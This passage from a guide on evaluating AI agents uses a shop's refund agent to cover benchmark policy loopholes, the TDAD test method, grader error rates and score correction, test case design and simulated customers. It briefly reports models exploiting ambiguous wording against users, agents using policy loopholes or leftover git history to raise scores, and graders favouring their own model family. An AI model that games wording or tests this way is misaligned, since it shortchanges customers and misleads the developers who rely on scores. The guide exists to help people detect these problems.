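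The agent is still partly to blame. An employee who noticed the same trick might suspect that the airline wouldn't like it and ask a supervisor. A model can also use an ambiguity against the customer. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) gave models goals that conflicted with a user's request. In one scenario, the model was told to keep as many rings as it could, and the user asked for "some gold rings". A model could exploit the wording by handing over only one. A refund agent told to keep costs down might read "within 30 days" just as narrowly.

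Gaps like these change scores. Cao audited τ²-bench's airline and retail policies and found 17 loopholes, five of which affected seven of the 50 airline tasks. GPT-5 passed 32.1% of its trials on those seven tasks and 64.5% on the rest, while the other two models scored only about five points lower on the seven than on the rest. If the seven tasks were simply harder, the strongest model's pass rate should have dropped least. Removing those tasks increases GPT-5's lead over Kimi-K2-Thinking from 12.5 to 16.2 points.

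Anthropic saw a larger effect when it corrected the airline tasks. On the original version, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70%, which suggests they were equally good. On the corrected version, they scored 87.8% and 77.4%. The corrections covered several kinds of error, so loopholes explain only part of the change.

The benchmark's maintainers later revised all seven tasks in τ³-bench but did not change the policy. As a result, two tasks that depend on the same clause now have opposite answers, with the upgrade trick allowed in one and refused in the other. Adding one sentence to the policy would have settled both, along with any future task that depends on that clause.

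In retail, Cao found two gaps in the policy, but neither affected any tasks because the tools rejected the disputed actions. The refund shop could get the same protection by having `issue_refund` reject any payment that brings the total refunded on an order above $100. Without any enforcement in the shop's software, every gap in the policy can affect the scores.

When an agent fails a check in a surprising way, the developer can show the transcript and the policy, without the check, to whoever owns the policy. If the policy doesn't settle whether the agent acted correctly, the owner should amend it, and the developer should update the check and give every variant the new text before rerunning the affected cases. If the policy is clear, the agent is at fault unless the check departs from the policy, in which case only the check needs to change.

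### Test-Driven AI Agent Definition

Rehan's Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD), published in March 2026, automates most of the work of turning a specification into a working prompt. The developer writes the specification, one coding assistant turns it into tests, and another edits the prompt and tool descriptions until the tests pass. Rehan calls this last step compiling the agent.

The specification is a YAML file, a plain-text format for structured data. For the refund agent, it might look roughly like this:

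```yaml
tools:
  issue_refund:
    requires: a match from verify_identity
policies:
  - id: P1
    priority: 1
    rule: Verify identity before any action on the account
decision_tree:
  - node: over_limit
    if: amount due > 100.00
    then: call escalate, do not call issue_refund
test_guidance:
  action:
    counts: [issue_refund]
    does_not_count: [get_order]
mutation_intents:
  - SKIP_IDENTITY_CHECK
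```

The priorities settle conflicts between policies, so that protecting personal data can outrank being helpful. The decision tree links each situation to the actions it requires. The test guidance gives examples for ambiguous words. Without them, the test-writing assistant may write contradictory tests. Given a request about "top customers", for instance, it might write one test that requires the agent to ask what "top" means and another that requires an immediate answer, and no prompt could pass both.

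The first assistant may write a test for a behaviour only if it can cite the clause that requires that behaviour. For each end point of the decision tree, it writes a basic test, then paraphrases the customer's message to see whether the agent still behaves the same way. It also writes pairs of tests that differ in one condition that should change the agent's behaviour. For the shop, a pair could be a $99 order and a $140 order.

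The conversations follow a script, and the tools return stored results. At the end of each turn, the agent must call a `respond` tool and fill in fields such as its decision and its place in the decision tree. Programs can therefore grade everything without a language model. However, the conversations are less realistic, because a scripted customer can't answer an unexpected question.

The second assistant refines the prompt using only the visible tests, which make up 40% to 70% of the total. It groups the failures by cause, makes the smallest prompt edit that addresses the largest group, and reruns the tests, for up to six rounds. If fewer than ten tests fail, it can work on those alone for up to eight attempts. The hidden tests contain most of the paraphrases, boundary values and paired conditions, and are stored separately where this assistant can't open them. It can't edit the visible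 tests either.

After the prompt is finished, a third assistant makes faulty versions of it, for example one that lets the agent skip the identity check. This is a form of mutation testing, which checks whether tests catch errors. A short probe first confirms that each fault changes the agent's behaviour. The mutation score is the share of confirmed faults that the visible tests catch.

Rehan tried TDAD on four agents, which handled customer support, data analysis, technical incidents and expense claims. Each had a first specification and a revised one with two or three changes, such as a new tool or a stricter policy. Rehan ran three trials per specification, 24 in all, and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role.

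| Measure | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Trials that compiled | 11 of 12 (92%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| Mean share of hidden tests passed | 97% | 78% |
| Mutation score (agent averages) | 86% to 100% | 100% |
| Share of tests for preserved first-version behaviour that still passed | Not applicable | 97% |

A trial was one run of the whole pipeline, and it compiled only if every visible test passed within the allowed number of rounds. Several failures came close, including a customer support run that passed 52 of 53 visible tests. Of the five failed revisions, two had contradictory tests and three ran out of rounds. In some failed runs, fixing either of two tests broke the other, which Rehan attributes to ambiguous wording in the specification. A developer can treat this pattern as a warning that a clause needs work. A typical run cost $2 to $3 in model fees and took 30 to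 60 minutes.

The other rows of the table cover only the trials that compiled, so the 78% averages seven of the 12 revised runs and leaves out the five worst, which did not compile. Even among those seven, the worst prompt passed every visible test but only 51.1% of the hidden ones. If the shop had relied on its visible tests, it would have released that agent.

The same assistant writes the visible and hidden tests from the same specification, which limits what the 97% can establish. If the assistant misreads the specification as excluding refunds on day 30, it will probably write that mistake into both sets. The second assistant will then teach the agent to refuse valid refunds, and the hidden tests will count those refusals as correct. Citing a clause doesn't prevent this, because the assistant can cite the right clause and still misread it. The hidden tests show whether a prompt generalises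 beyond the visible examples, but not whether the tests match what the shop meant. Checking that would require separate cases written by someone who hasn't seen the generated tests.

The mutation scores have a similar weakness, because each specification lists only five to seven faults, which the developer has to think of in advance. The test-writing assistant receives the file containing this list, so it may have aimed its tests at those faults. The scores also leave out the 13% of planned faults for which the third assistant couldn't get the agent's behaviour to change, and Rehan notes that some of these could be real blind spots.

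Rehan didn't measure reliability over repeated runs, although the paper recommends running each ordinary test 10 times and each high-risk test 50 times before release. The experiments also didn't compare TDAD with other methods of improving prompts or test which of its safeguards matter. All four agents were small, with decision trees of 10 to 14 nodes, about the size the refund agent would need. The test-writing assistant avoided producing truly hostile or profane messages, so the shop's staff would have to write the abusive customers' messages themselves.

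## Choosing graders and measuring their errors

Once the shop has listed its constraints, it needs a grader for each one. Anthropic recommends using programs where possible, language models where programs won't work, and people mainly to check the other two.

| Grader | What it can settle for the refund agent | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Whether the refunds table has one new row for $64, and whether an identity match came first | Time to write it, then almost nothing per trial | Rejects valid work in an unexpected form, such as "64 dollars" instead of "$64" |
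| Language model | Whether a reply was courteous, or a refusal properly explained | At least one model call per trial, plus human labels to check it | Misses a detail in a long transcript, or changes its verdict on a second reading |
| Person | The same, plus cases where the policy is unclear | Minutes per transcript | Gets tired, or disagrees with a colleague |

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) argues that most graders have only two of three desirable properties: being cheap to run at scale, measuring what people want, and being hard to exploit. Tests are cheap to run at scale and fairly hard to exploit, but they cover only a small part of what people want. LLM graders are also cheap and cover more of what people want, but a stronger agent can learn to exploit them. Expert reviewers can judge what people want and are hard to fool, but there are never enough of them.

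*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared grading programs with an LLM grader on 120 attempts at tasks in desktop software. The programs agreed with human annotators on 113 attempts, and the LLM grader agreed with them on 95. The LLM grader worked from screenshots and the agent's record of its actions, while the programs read the application's state. If an agent typed two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two adjacent cells, the screenshot could look fine.

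The comparison somewhat favors programs. The benchmark leaves out 17 tasks that programs couldn't fully check, such as ones that depend on whether an arrow in a diagram visibly connects two boxes. The programs also needed repairs, which raised their agreement with the annotators from 85.2% to 94.1%. An LLM grader that could query the refunds table would also have much better evidence than a screenshot provides.

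People are the usual standard for judging other graders, but they make mistakes too. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three people labelled 100 agent transcripts, and any two of them agreed about 89% of the time. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, found less agreement on web tasks. Their annotators' Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.53 to 0.57. When the annotators then read an LLM grader's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. Some may have deferred to the grader, but it had usually pointed to a failure they had missed. Refund conversations are shorter than most web tasks, so the shop's staff should find them easier to judge.

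### State checks and transcript checks

A state check is the better default because it tests only the outcome, which leaves the agent free to choose how to reach it. *One Success Isn't Reliability* adds other checks only for requirements that can't be verified from the database, such as not telling the customer a hotel's confidential classification.

Anthropic finds it too rigid for a transcript check to require every trial to repeat a reference solution's tool calls in order. Suppose the shop's reference solution calls `verify_identity`, `get_order` and `issue_refund`. The table compares a check for that exact sequence of tool names with a check that an identity match came before the refund.

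| What the agent does | Exact sequence | Match before refund |
|---|---|---|
| Verifies (match), looks up the order, refunds | Pass | Pass |
| Looks up the order, verifies (match), refunds | Fail | Pass |
| Verifies (no match, the customer mistyped), verifies (match), looks up the order, refunds | Fail | Pass |
| Verifies (no match), looks up the order, refunds | Pass | Fail |

The exact-sequence grader is wrong in three of the four rows. It rejects two valid trials and accepts the trial in which the agent paid someone who had failed the identity check.

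The identity check is still justified, because the policy requires it and an agent that pays without verifying anyone will eventually pay the wrong person. Other procedural rules matter much less. *Willful Disobedience* examined 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with perfect scores on τ²-bench and found at least one procedural violation in 48 of them. One common violation was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which few customers would notice. If the shop failed trials for that, it could choose a variant because of its message format.

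### Partial credit and averages

Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several components. A support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to pay the refund is better than one that fails immediately, but both would fail under pass/fail grading.

An agent can get a high partial score and still be unreliable. In OpenComputer, GPT-5.4 passed an average of 88.4% of the checks per task but fully completed only 68.3% of the tasks. Agents can also rank differently on the two measures. Gemini-3-Flash completed more tasks than EvoCUA-8B (16.4% against 10.9%) but passed a slightly smaller average share of checks (37.0% against 38.1%).

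Partial credit also depends on how the checks overlap. If the agent refunds the customer's kettle instead of the headphones, it gets the order number wrong, probably gets the amount wrong, and changes another order, so it can fail three checks for one mistake. Rosset and colleagues therefore advise writing criteria that don't overlap.

Averaging different kinds of score can also hide differences in performance. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov et al., 2026) rates coding assistants by averaging the pass rate on formal checks with five scores from LLM graders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had nearly the same average in two agent harnesses, 70.2 and 70.1, although it passed the formal checks in 81.2% of trials in the first and 90.6% in the second. A much lower score for tool use in the second harness offset the higher pass rate.

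As the previous section showed, a weighted total suits the refund rules badly. Cao and colleagues use the term "corrupt success" for cases where an agent reaches the correct final state by breaking a mandatory rule, and they object to scoring schemes that let good marks elsewhere make up for the violation. The shop can pass a trial only if it meets every mandatory constraint, and still report the pass rate for each constraint to show the developer what to fix.

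### Instructions for an LLM grader

For courtesy, the shop needs an LLM grader. Anthropic suggests a separate grader for each dimension of quality, with its own rubric, meaning a written list of criteria. It also suggests letting the grader answer "unknown" when it lacks the evidence. A rubric for courtesy might read:

```
Fail if the agent insults, mocks or blames the customer.
Fail if the agent refuses a refund without giving a reason.
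Ignore whether the refund decision was correct.
Answer PASS, FAIL or UNKNOWN, and quote the deciding message.
```

Without the third line, the grader might mark a polite refusal as rude because the customer deserved the money. The developer should also finish the rubric before the grader sees any transcripts. When Rosset and colleagues had a model write and apply a rubric in one step, it tailored the criteria to what the agent had done. Models also made up requirements that weren't in the task.

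Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, took verdicts that an LLM grader had got right on the full transcript, hid part of the transcript and asked the grader again. When they replaced several tool calls with one summary action, 31.0% of the correct verdicts became wrong or disappeared. Shortening the earlier history had the same effect on 20.3%. Restoring the hidden evidence recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts, so the shop should give its grader the original tool calls and results.

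The same experiment shows the effect of the "unknown" option. With tool calls hidden, graders that answered directly gave a wrong verdict 15.8% of the time and no verdict 0.7% of the time. Graders that first had to judge whether the visible evidence was sufficient were wrong 10.6% of the time and gave no verdict 24.0% of the time, which leaves many more trials for people to grade. The shop shouldn't drop the trials without a verdict or count them as failures, because one variant may produce more of them than the other.

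LLM graders may also favour their own model family. Podivilov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same pairs of transcripts, one from each model. The graders picked different winners in 23% of comparisons. In 18% each preferred its own family's agent, and in 5% each preferred the other's. About half of the net bias came from ratings of how pleasant the agent was to work with. Both graders still preferred the GPT-5.5 agent on average. This bias matters little for the shop's first comparison because both variants use the same model, but it would matter if the shop compared models.

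### How grading errors change a score

A grader can make two kinds of mistake. A false acceptance passes a trial that violates the task, and a false rejection fails a trial that satisfies it. Two rates describe how often the grader avoids them:

- **TPR** (true positive rate) is the share of correct trials that the grader passes. The false rejection rate is 1 − TPR.
- **TNR** (true negative rate) is the share of incorrect trials that the grader fails. The false acceptance rate is 1 − TNR.

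Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a grader makes its errors on correct or incorrect trials. If 90% of trials are correct, a grader that passes everything is 90% accurate, with a true positive rate (TPR) of 1 and a true negative rate (TNR) of 0.

Recent measurements on agent transcripts mostly show that LLM graders rarely accept a failure but reject a good deal of correct work. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) compares human and LLM judgments of the same 80 tasks, performed by agents that operate computers. The table compares its results with those for the LLM grader that Rosset and colleagues built and for WebVoyager's older grader, which they ran with two different models.

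| Grader and test | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|
| Rosset and colleagues, own grader, 140 trials | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| The same grader, 106 other trials | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| WebVoyager's grader with GPT-4o, the same 140 trials | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| WebVoyager's grader with GPT-5.2, the same 140 trials | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, first agent, 43 tasks | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, second agent, 37 tasks | 0.73 | 1.00 |

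The two WebVoyager rows show that upgrading the model behind a grader can reduce false acceptances while increasing false rejections. A developer who upgrades the grader halfway through a comparison will see scores change even if the agent hasn't.

A grader's reliability also depends on the question. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that LLM graders agreed well with people on narrow questions, such as whether a coding agent had damaged its environment. The graders struggled to decide whether the agent had followed its instructions, which required tracking every action through a long log.

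To see what these errors do to a score, let *p* be the true share of correct trials. Out of all trials, a share *p* is correct, and the grader passes TPR of those. The remaining 1 − *p* is incorrect, and the grader wrongly passes 1 − TNR of those. Adding the two groups gives:

```
observed pass rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − TNR)
```

Suppose the grader has a TPR of 0.70 and a TNR of 0.95, close to those of Rosset and colleagues' grader. The prompt variant actually completes 60% of its trials and the tool variant 70%.

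| | Prompt variant | Tool variant |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 60% | 70% |
| Correct trials that pass | 0.60 × 0.70 = 42% | 0.70 × 0.70 = 49% |
| Incorrect trials that pass | 0.40 × 0.05 = 2% | 0.30 × 0.05 = 1.5% |
| Observed pass rate | 44% | 50.5% |

Both scores are far too low, and the gap has shrunk from 10 points to 6.5. Rearranging the formula shows why:

```
observed pass rate = (1 − TNR) + p × (TPR + TNR − 1)
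```

The first term is the same for both variants, so it cancels when we subtract the scores. The measured gap is therefore the true gap multiplied by TPR + TNR − 1, which is called Youden's J and is 0.65 here. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. A smaller gap is harder to distinguish from chance, so in this example the shop would need about 2.6 times as many trials to detect it equally reliably.

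*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* reports a real case of this shrinkage. Its two agents passed 11.6% and 40.5% of their tasks according to the human labels, a gap of 28.9 points, but 9.3% and 29.7% according to the LLM grader, a gap of 20.4 points. The grader never accepted a failure, so false rejections caused all of the shrinkage, though there were only five.

A low false acceptance rate can also mislead when failures are rare. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), LLM graders looked for unsafe actions that researchers had planted in the records of clinical agents. Their repeated verdicts agreed in 93.4% of cases. But if only 1% of records contained an unsafe action, just 25% of the best grader's warnings would be correct. If 5% did, 63% of its warnings would be correct. If the refund agent is rude once in a hundred conversations, most of the courtesy grader's complaints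 could be false alarms.

### When the worse variant wins

So far we have assumed that the grader makes the same errors on both variants. Such errors shrink the measured gap between the variants but don't change which one scores higher. If the errors differ between variants, the worse variant can score higher.

Suppose the grader searches the agent's messages for the amount written with a dollar sign. The prompt variant nearly always writes "$64", while the tool variant often writes "64 dollars", which is equally correct. The grader passes 95% of the prompt variant's correct trials but only 70% of the tool variant's. Its TNR is 0.95 for both.

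```
prompt variant: 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 59%
tool variant:   0.70 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 50.5%
```

The prompt variant appears 8.5 points better but is actually 10 points worse. Running more trials makes the developer more confident in the wrong choice, because the error is systematic.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which LLM graders reversed the ranking of two models that had answered biology exam questions. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one grader put it 12.7 points behind and another put it 11.5 behind. Both graders were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for Qwen than for Gemma.

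Graders of agent transcripts, which are more complex than exam answers, also have uneven errors. Rosset and colleagues compared the grader from Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of web tasks, with their own. The benchmark's grader passed 23% of a small agent's failures and 49% of the failures by an agent using GPT-5. The exact figures are uncertain because the grader used as the reference is also an LLM. Anthropic describes a clearer case in a benchmark from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. Some tasks asked the agent to reach a stated score, but the grader required it to exceed that score, so models that followed the instruction were marked lower than models that ignored it.

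### Correcting scores with human labels

To measure a grader's errors, people label a random sample of trials without seeing its verdicts. This is called calibration. Suppose staff label 200 of the tool variant's trials and find 140 correct and 60 incorrect. If the grader passed 98 of the 140 and failed 57 of the 60, its estimated TPR is 0.70 and its TNR 0.95. Solving the earlier formula for *p* then gives a corrected pass rate:

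```
estimated true rate = (observed pass rate + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)
                    = (0.505 − 0.05) / 0.65
                    = 70%
```

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests. The correction still works if the share of correct trials differs between the labelled sample and the later test, as long as the grader's TPR and TNR stay the same.

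The corrected score is subject to uncertainty from both the labels and the trials. If the shop used those 200 labels to correct the grader's score on 1,000 further trials, the 95% confidence interval would be about 10 points either side of 70%. The 200 labels alone would give about 6 points either side, so this grader isn't accurate enough to make the correction worthwhile. Lee and colleagues found a similar result on real data. None of the seven LLM graders they tested on a benchmark of chatbot answers was good enough for the corrected score to improve on the human labels alone, though one grader was good enough on an easier benchmark.

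Another method, PPI++, starts from the human pass rate on the labelled trials and adjusts it using the grader's verdicts on the unlabelled ones. It gives a poor grader little weight, so the result then depends mostly on the human labels. Fiedler found that it worked best of the methods compared, but it needs human labels for each variant.

Correcting both variants' scores with labels from only one can make the comparison worse. If the shop measured the grader only on the prompt variant, it would find a TPR of 0.95 and apply it to both. The prompt variant's corrected score would be 60%, which is right, but the tool variant's would be 50.6%, nearly 20 points too low. The prompt variant's false lead would grow from 8.5 points to 9.4. In Fiedler's biology example, a correction with shared labels enlarged an error in the wrong direction from −12.7 points to −33.0.

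Fiedler therefore advises measuring TPR + TNR − 1 separately for each variant. A low value makes any correction unstable, and a large difference between variants rules out shared labels. A small difference doesn't guarantee that shared labels are safe. On maths questions, where the two models were practically tied, the difference could have been due to chance, yet the shared correction still produced a false winner.

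Calibration can also fail because of the labels. If staff wrongly think day 30 is too late for a refund, the correction will move the scores towards their mistake. And if the developer adjusts a rubric until it matches a set of labels, the grader's agreement with those labels will overstate its accuracy. Rosset and colleagues developed their grader on the 140 trials in the table. Its false acceptance rate was 0.01 on those trials and 0.08 on 106 trials that an outside firm labelled, although the tasks and annotators also differed. The shop should set aside some labelled trials and use them only for the final measurement.

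The shop may not need all this for its first comparison. Two variants with 150 trials each produce 300 transcripts, which one person could read in 15 hours at three minutes each. Reading them would also reveal the "64 dollars" problem, which is easier to fix in the grader than to correct in the score. Calibration becomes more useful as the shop tests more variants and can't read every transcript.

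### Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from the papers' code and data. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%, then 95% after people fixed faults in the grading and used a less restrictive agent harness. Most of the measured gain came from the harness change.

The benchmark's maintainers give the steps in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*:

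| Agent harness | Grading | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent, the maintainers' standard harness | Original | 42% |
| Claude Code | Original | 78% |
| Claude Code | Corrected by hand | 95% |

Changing the harness from CORE-Agent to Claude Code added 36 points, and correcting the grading then added 17. Correcting the grading first might have split the gain differently, but nobody reports a score for CORE-Agent with corrected grading. The older Claude Opus 4.1 did worse with Claude Code (42%) than with CORE-Agent (51%). The maintainers don't know why the change affected the models differently, but they suggest that newer models may be better tuned to Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, may hold stronger ones back.

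The maintainers had run each task three times by hand and accepted answers within a range based on those runs. When all three runs gave the same number, the range left no room for rounding, so the grader could reject "96.12" when the reference answer was "96.124991…". Other tasks were ambiguous, and the grader accepted only one reading. The maintainers regraded eight of Opus 4.5's answers from wrong to right and removed one task that had become impossible because its dataset was no longer online.

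When they built the benchmark, the best agents scored only about 20%, so they didn't notice these faults. Opus 4.5 often solved tasks correctly in ways they hadn't anticipated, and the grader marked those solutions wrong. The shop's grader could do the same to its better variant if that variant finds more unusual correct solutions.

The 95% also isn't directly comparable with the other scores on the leaderboard. *CORE-Bench Hard* lists a manually validated score for this one entry, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, in second place with 62%, still has its automatic grade.

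## Choosing the test cases

Graders can only judge the situations that the test cases create. If no case involves an order above $100, a variant that never calls `escalate` can score as well as one that always calls it when it should. For the headphones refund, the developer might write this case:

```yaml
starting_state:
  today: 2026-03-13
  orders:
    - {id: 1001, item: headphones, price: 64.00, delivered: 2026-03-01}
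    - {id: 1002, item: kettle, price: 38.00, delivered: 2026-02-20}
instruction: >
  You want your money back for the headphones.
  Give your postcode and order number only if the agent asks.
constraints:
  - one new refund, for order 1001 and $64.00
  - order 1002 unchanged
  - identity match before issue_refund
  - a message states the amount
reference_solution:
  - verify_identity, get_order(1001), issue_refund(1001, 64.00)
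  - tell the customer "$64.00"
```

The starting state includes a fixed date. If the case used the computer's own clock, the correct outcome would change from a refund to a refusal after 19 days. The instruction is for the simulated customer, and the agent sees only what that customer types.

A reference solution is a known correct way to complete a test case. Anthropic recommends writing one because it proves that the case is solvable and that the graders accept a correct attempt. If a strong model fails a case in every one of many trials, the cause is more likely to be a broken case than an incapable model.

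A test case is hard to grade without a starting state and a reference solution. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026) includes a sample case with neither. Its prompt is "What are the latest developments in AI?", and the expected behavior is a web search and a factual answer. The right answer also changes every week.

### Cases before there is an agent

Anthropic suggests starting with the checks the team already does by hand before a release, then adding failures from the bug tracker and the support queue, prioritizing those that affect users most. The shop has no agent yet, but it has records of refunds its staff handled. To turn a record into a case, the developer replaces the customer's personal details and rebuilds the database as it was when the customer wrote. The developer must also compare the recorded decision with the policy, because an employee may have made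 an exception and refunded an order on day 33.

Support records contain mostly ordinary requests and may never include an order for exactly $100.00, so the developer also goes through the policy and writes at least one case on each side of every rule. Staff can add situations that neither source suggests, such as a customer who received two parcels and wants to return one. Anthropic encourages product managers, customer success managers and salespeople to contribute cases themselves, with help from a coding assistant.

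Test cases borrowed from a public benchmark may not match the work the agent will do. Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, compared 2,487 tasks from five coding benchmarks. They measured how widely each reference solution spread across the code, how much it added relative to what it removed, and how central and complex the affected code was. Every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two of these measures, even when both were meant to test the same kind of work. Shayanfar and colleagues advise teams to compare a benchmark's tasks with work the team has already completed. A retail benchmark, for example, may include changes to pending orders, which the refund agent can't make.

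Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 cases, because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects that a small suite can detect. Some teams put off testing because they think they need hundreds. A mature agent improves in smaller steps, so it needs more cases or harder ones. The next section covers how many cases a particular comparison requires.

### Ten cases for the refund agent

The shop could begin with these ten, then add variations on each.

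| Case | What differs from the plain refund | Correct outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Plain refund | Nothing: $64 headphones, delivered 12 days ago | Refund of $64 |
| Paraphrase | The customer writes "these hurt my ears, I want my cash back" | Refund of $64 |
| Late request | Delivered 45 days ago | No refund |
| Day 30 | Delivered 30 days ago | Refund of $64 |
| Day 31 | Delivered 31 days ago | No refund |
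| At the limit | The headphones cost $100.00 | Refund of $100 |
| Over the limit | The headphones cost $100.01 | A ticket and no refund |
| Failed identity check | The customer's details don't match the account | No refund |
| Same price | The kettle also costs $64 | Refund on the headphones only |
| Question only | The customer asks how long refunds take | No refund |

The paraphrase and the late request serve the same purposes as the paraphrases and paired tests in Rehan's TDAD. An agent that issues a refund for both the plain request and the late one has ignored the delivery date. If the two requests also differed in the product and the customer's anger, a failure would be harder to explain.

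In the same-price case, an agent that confuses the two orders will pay the right amount on the wrong order. A grader that checks only the amount would miss this mistake when the kettle costs $64, the same as the other order, but would catch it if the kettle cost $38.

A refund is due in five of the ten cases. Suppose an agent calls `verify_identity`, ignores the result and refunds every customer. It would pass those five cases and fail the other five. It would score 100% on a suite made up only of valid refund requests. An agent that refused everyone would pass four of the five cases where no refund is due, failing the over-the-limit case because it opened no ticket.

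When Anthropic built tests for web search in Claude.ai, it included both queries that need a search, such as the weather, and queries that don't, such as who founded Apple. With only the first kind, developers could have ended up with a model that searches for almost everything. Finding the right balance took many rounds of changes to both the prompt and the tests.

However, a balanced suite doesn't match the shop's real traffic. Suppose a refund is due in 80% of real requests, and the two variants have these pass rates:

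| | Refund due | Refund not due | Balanced suite | Weighted by traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt variant | 95% | 70% | 82.5% | 90% |
| Tool variant | 88% | 82% | 85% | 86.8% |

The tool variant scores higher on the balanced suite, but the prompt variant scores higher once the developer weights the two groups by traffic. Neither average accounts for how serious each kind of mistake is, and paying a fraudster may be worse than making an honest customer ask twice. The shop should report the two groups separately and let the manager decide how much each kind of mistake matters.

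### A clean start for every trial

If trials shared a database, the second agent to attempt the plain refund would correctly decline to pay again, and the grader would fail it.

Data left over from earlier trials can also raise scores, as it did in Anthropic's tests when Claude read the git history of earlier attempts. An old row in the shop's refunds table would show the agent which order to refund and for how much. The developer should therefore delete the whole environment after each trial, including caches and logs, and rebuild it from a saved copy.

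Trials can affect each other even without shared data. Anthropic points out that if ten trials run on one overloaded machine and all time out, the failures share a cause unrelated to the agent, so they aren't independent.

### Cases from production transcripts

Once the agent is live, its own mistakes become a source of cases. Min, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TraceDance*, automated this for 252,557 recorded sessions with two agent harnesses, Claude Code and OpenClaw. A developer describes an unwanted behaviour in plain language, such as retrying a failed command without changing it. The system then works in three steps:

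1. Programs search the sessions for visible signs of the behaviour, such as two identical calls after an error.
2. A cheap language model reads the candidates and confirms which ones really show it.
3. The system cuts each confirmed transcript just before the bad decision.

The model under test receives the transcript up to the cut and produces one turn, which three LLM graders score against a rubric. Nothing executes that turn, so the method works even for tools that the tester can't access. The method produced 107 benchmarks with 4,125 cases. When two people independently checked 100 cases, both confirmed the unwanted behaviour in 84 of them.

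Nine models passed an average of only 26.7% of the cases. Every case starts at a point where another agent went wrong, so the failure rate doesn't measure how often the models misbehave in their work overall. In 57% of the failed responses, the model avoided the unwanted behaviour but didn't fully meet the rest of the rubric.

The shop could test whether a new version repeats a known mistake by cutting a transcript just before the old agent paid an unverified customer and seeing what the new version does next. These cases are less useful for comparing whole variants, because the transcript contains the old agent's messages, and a better variant might have verified the customer at the start and never reached that point.

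To make a comparison, the shop must rebuild the starting state and run the conversation from the beginning. *Trace2Eval* (2026) does this for coding agents by recovering the user's files and software environment from recorded sessions. Its cases also keep the broad mix of requests that users make, while SWE-bench cases are mostly programming and bug fixing.

Rerunning a conversation raises another problem, because the customer's recorded replies may no longer fit. "No, the other order" makes no sense if the new agent has picked the right order. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) tested several ways of simulating the user in 89 recorded coding sessions. One simulator could send only the user's recorded messages, each when a stated condition was met. In 96.1% of its replays, it accepted whatever the agent did, or just told it to continue, at least once.

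The paper's own simulator works from a list of what the user wanted and what prompted each request. It gave such passive replies in only 5.6% of replays, but in 52.2% it asked for work that the real user never requested.

### Simulated customers

Most conversational test suites use a language model as the customer, and this affects the scores. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, then gave the same tasks to 31 simulators. The same agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and, depending on the simulator, in up to 77.8% of conversations with a simulated customer.

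The simulators were too cooperative. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's. Simulators also tended to give names and order numbers in full at the start, while a real customer might write only that they need help with a return. When the researchers prompted one simulator to behave more like the people in the study, some of its behavior improved, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

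Tests with simulated customers can also underestimate how often an agent succeeds with real people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) grouped 18 retail tasks by how often an agent completed them with a simulated customer. On the tasks it never completed in simulation, the agent succeeded with 30.8% of American participants. On those it completed 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded with 39%. Chance may explain part of this pattern, since each group had only three tasks, each task had only five simulated runs, and an agent that scores 0% on a task in simulation can't do worse with people.

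In the same study, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of those with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Simulated results were also further from the real ones for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A shop that tests only with simulated customers could miss a difference like this.

A simulator can also break its instructions. Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, kept the agent fixed and tested seven models as the simulator on 375 tasks. In 24.4% of the successful conversations, the simulated customer had violated its instructions. One claimed to have turned off airplane mode on a phone when it hadn't. The agent's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% depending on the simulator, although each simulator attempted each task only once, so some of that spread may be chance.

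The most common violation was giving information before the agent asked for it. This barely changed the pass rate, but in successful conversations the agent made about one fewer tool call on average, so the task had become easier. If the refund customer opens with a postcode and order number, the developer can't tell whether the agent would have asked for them.

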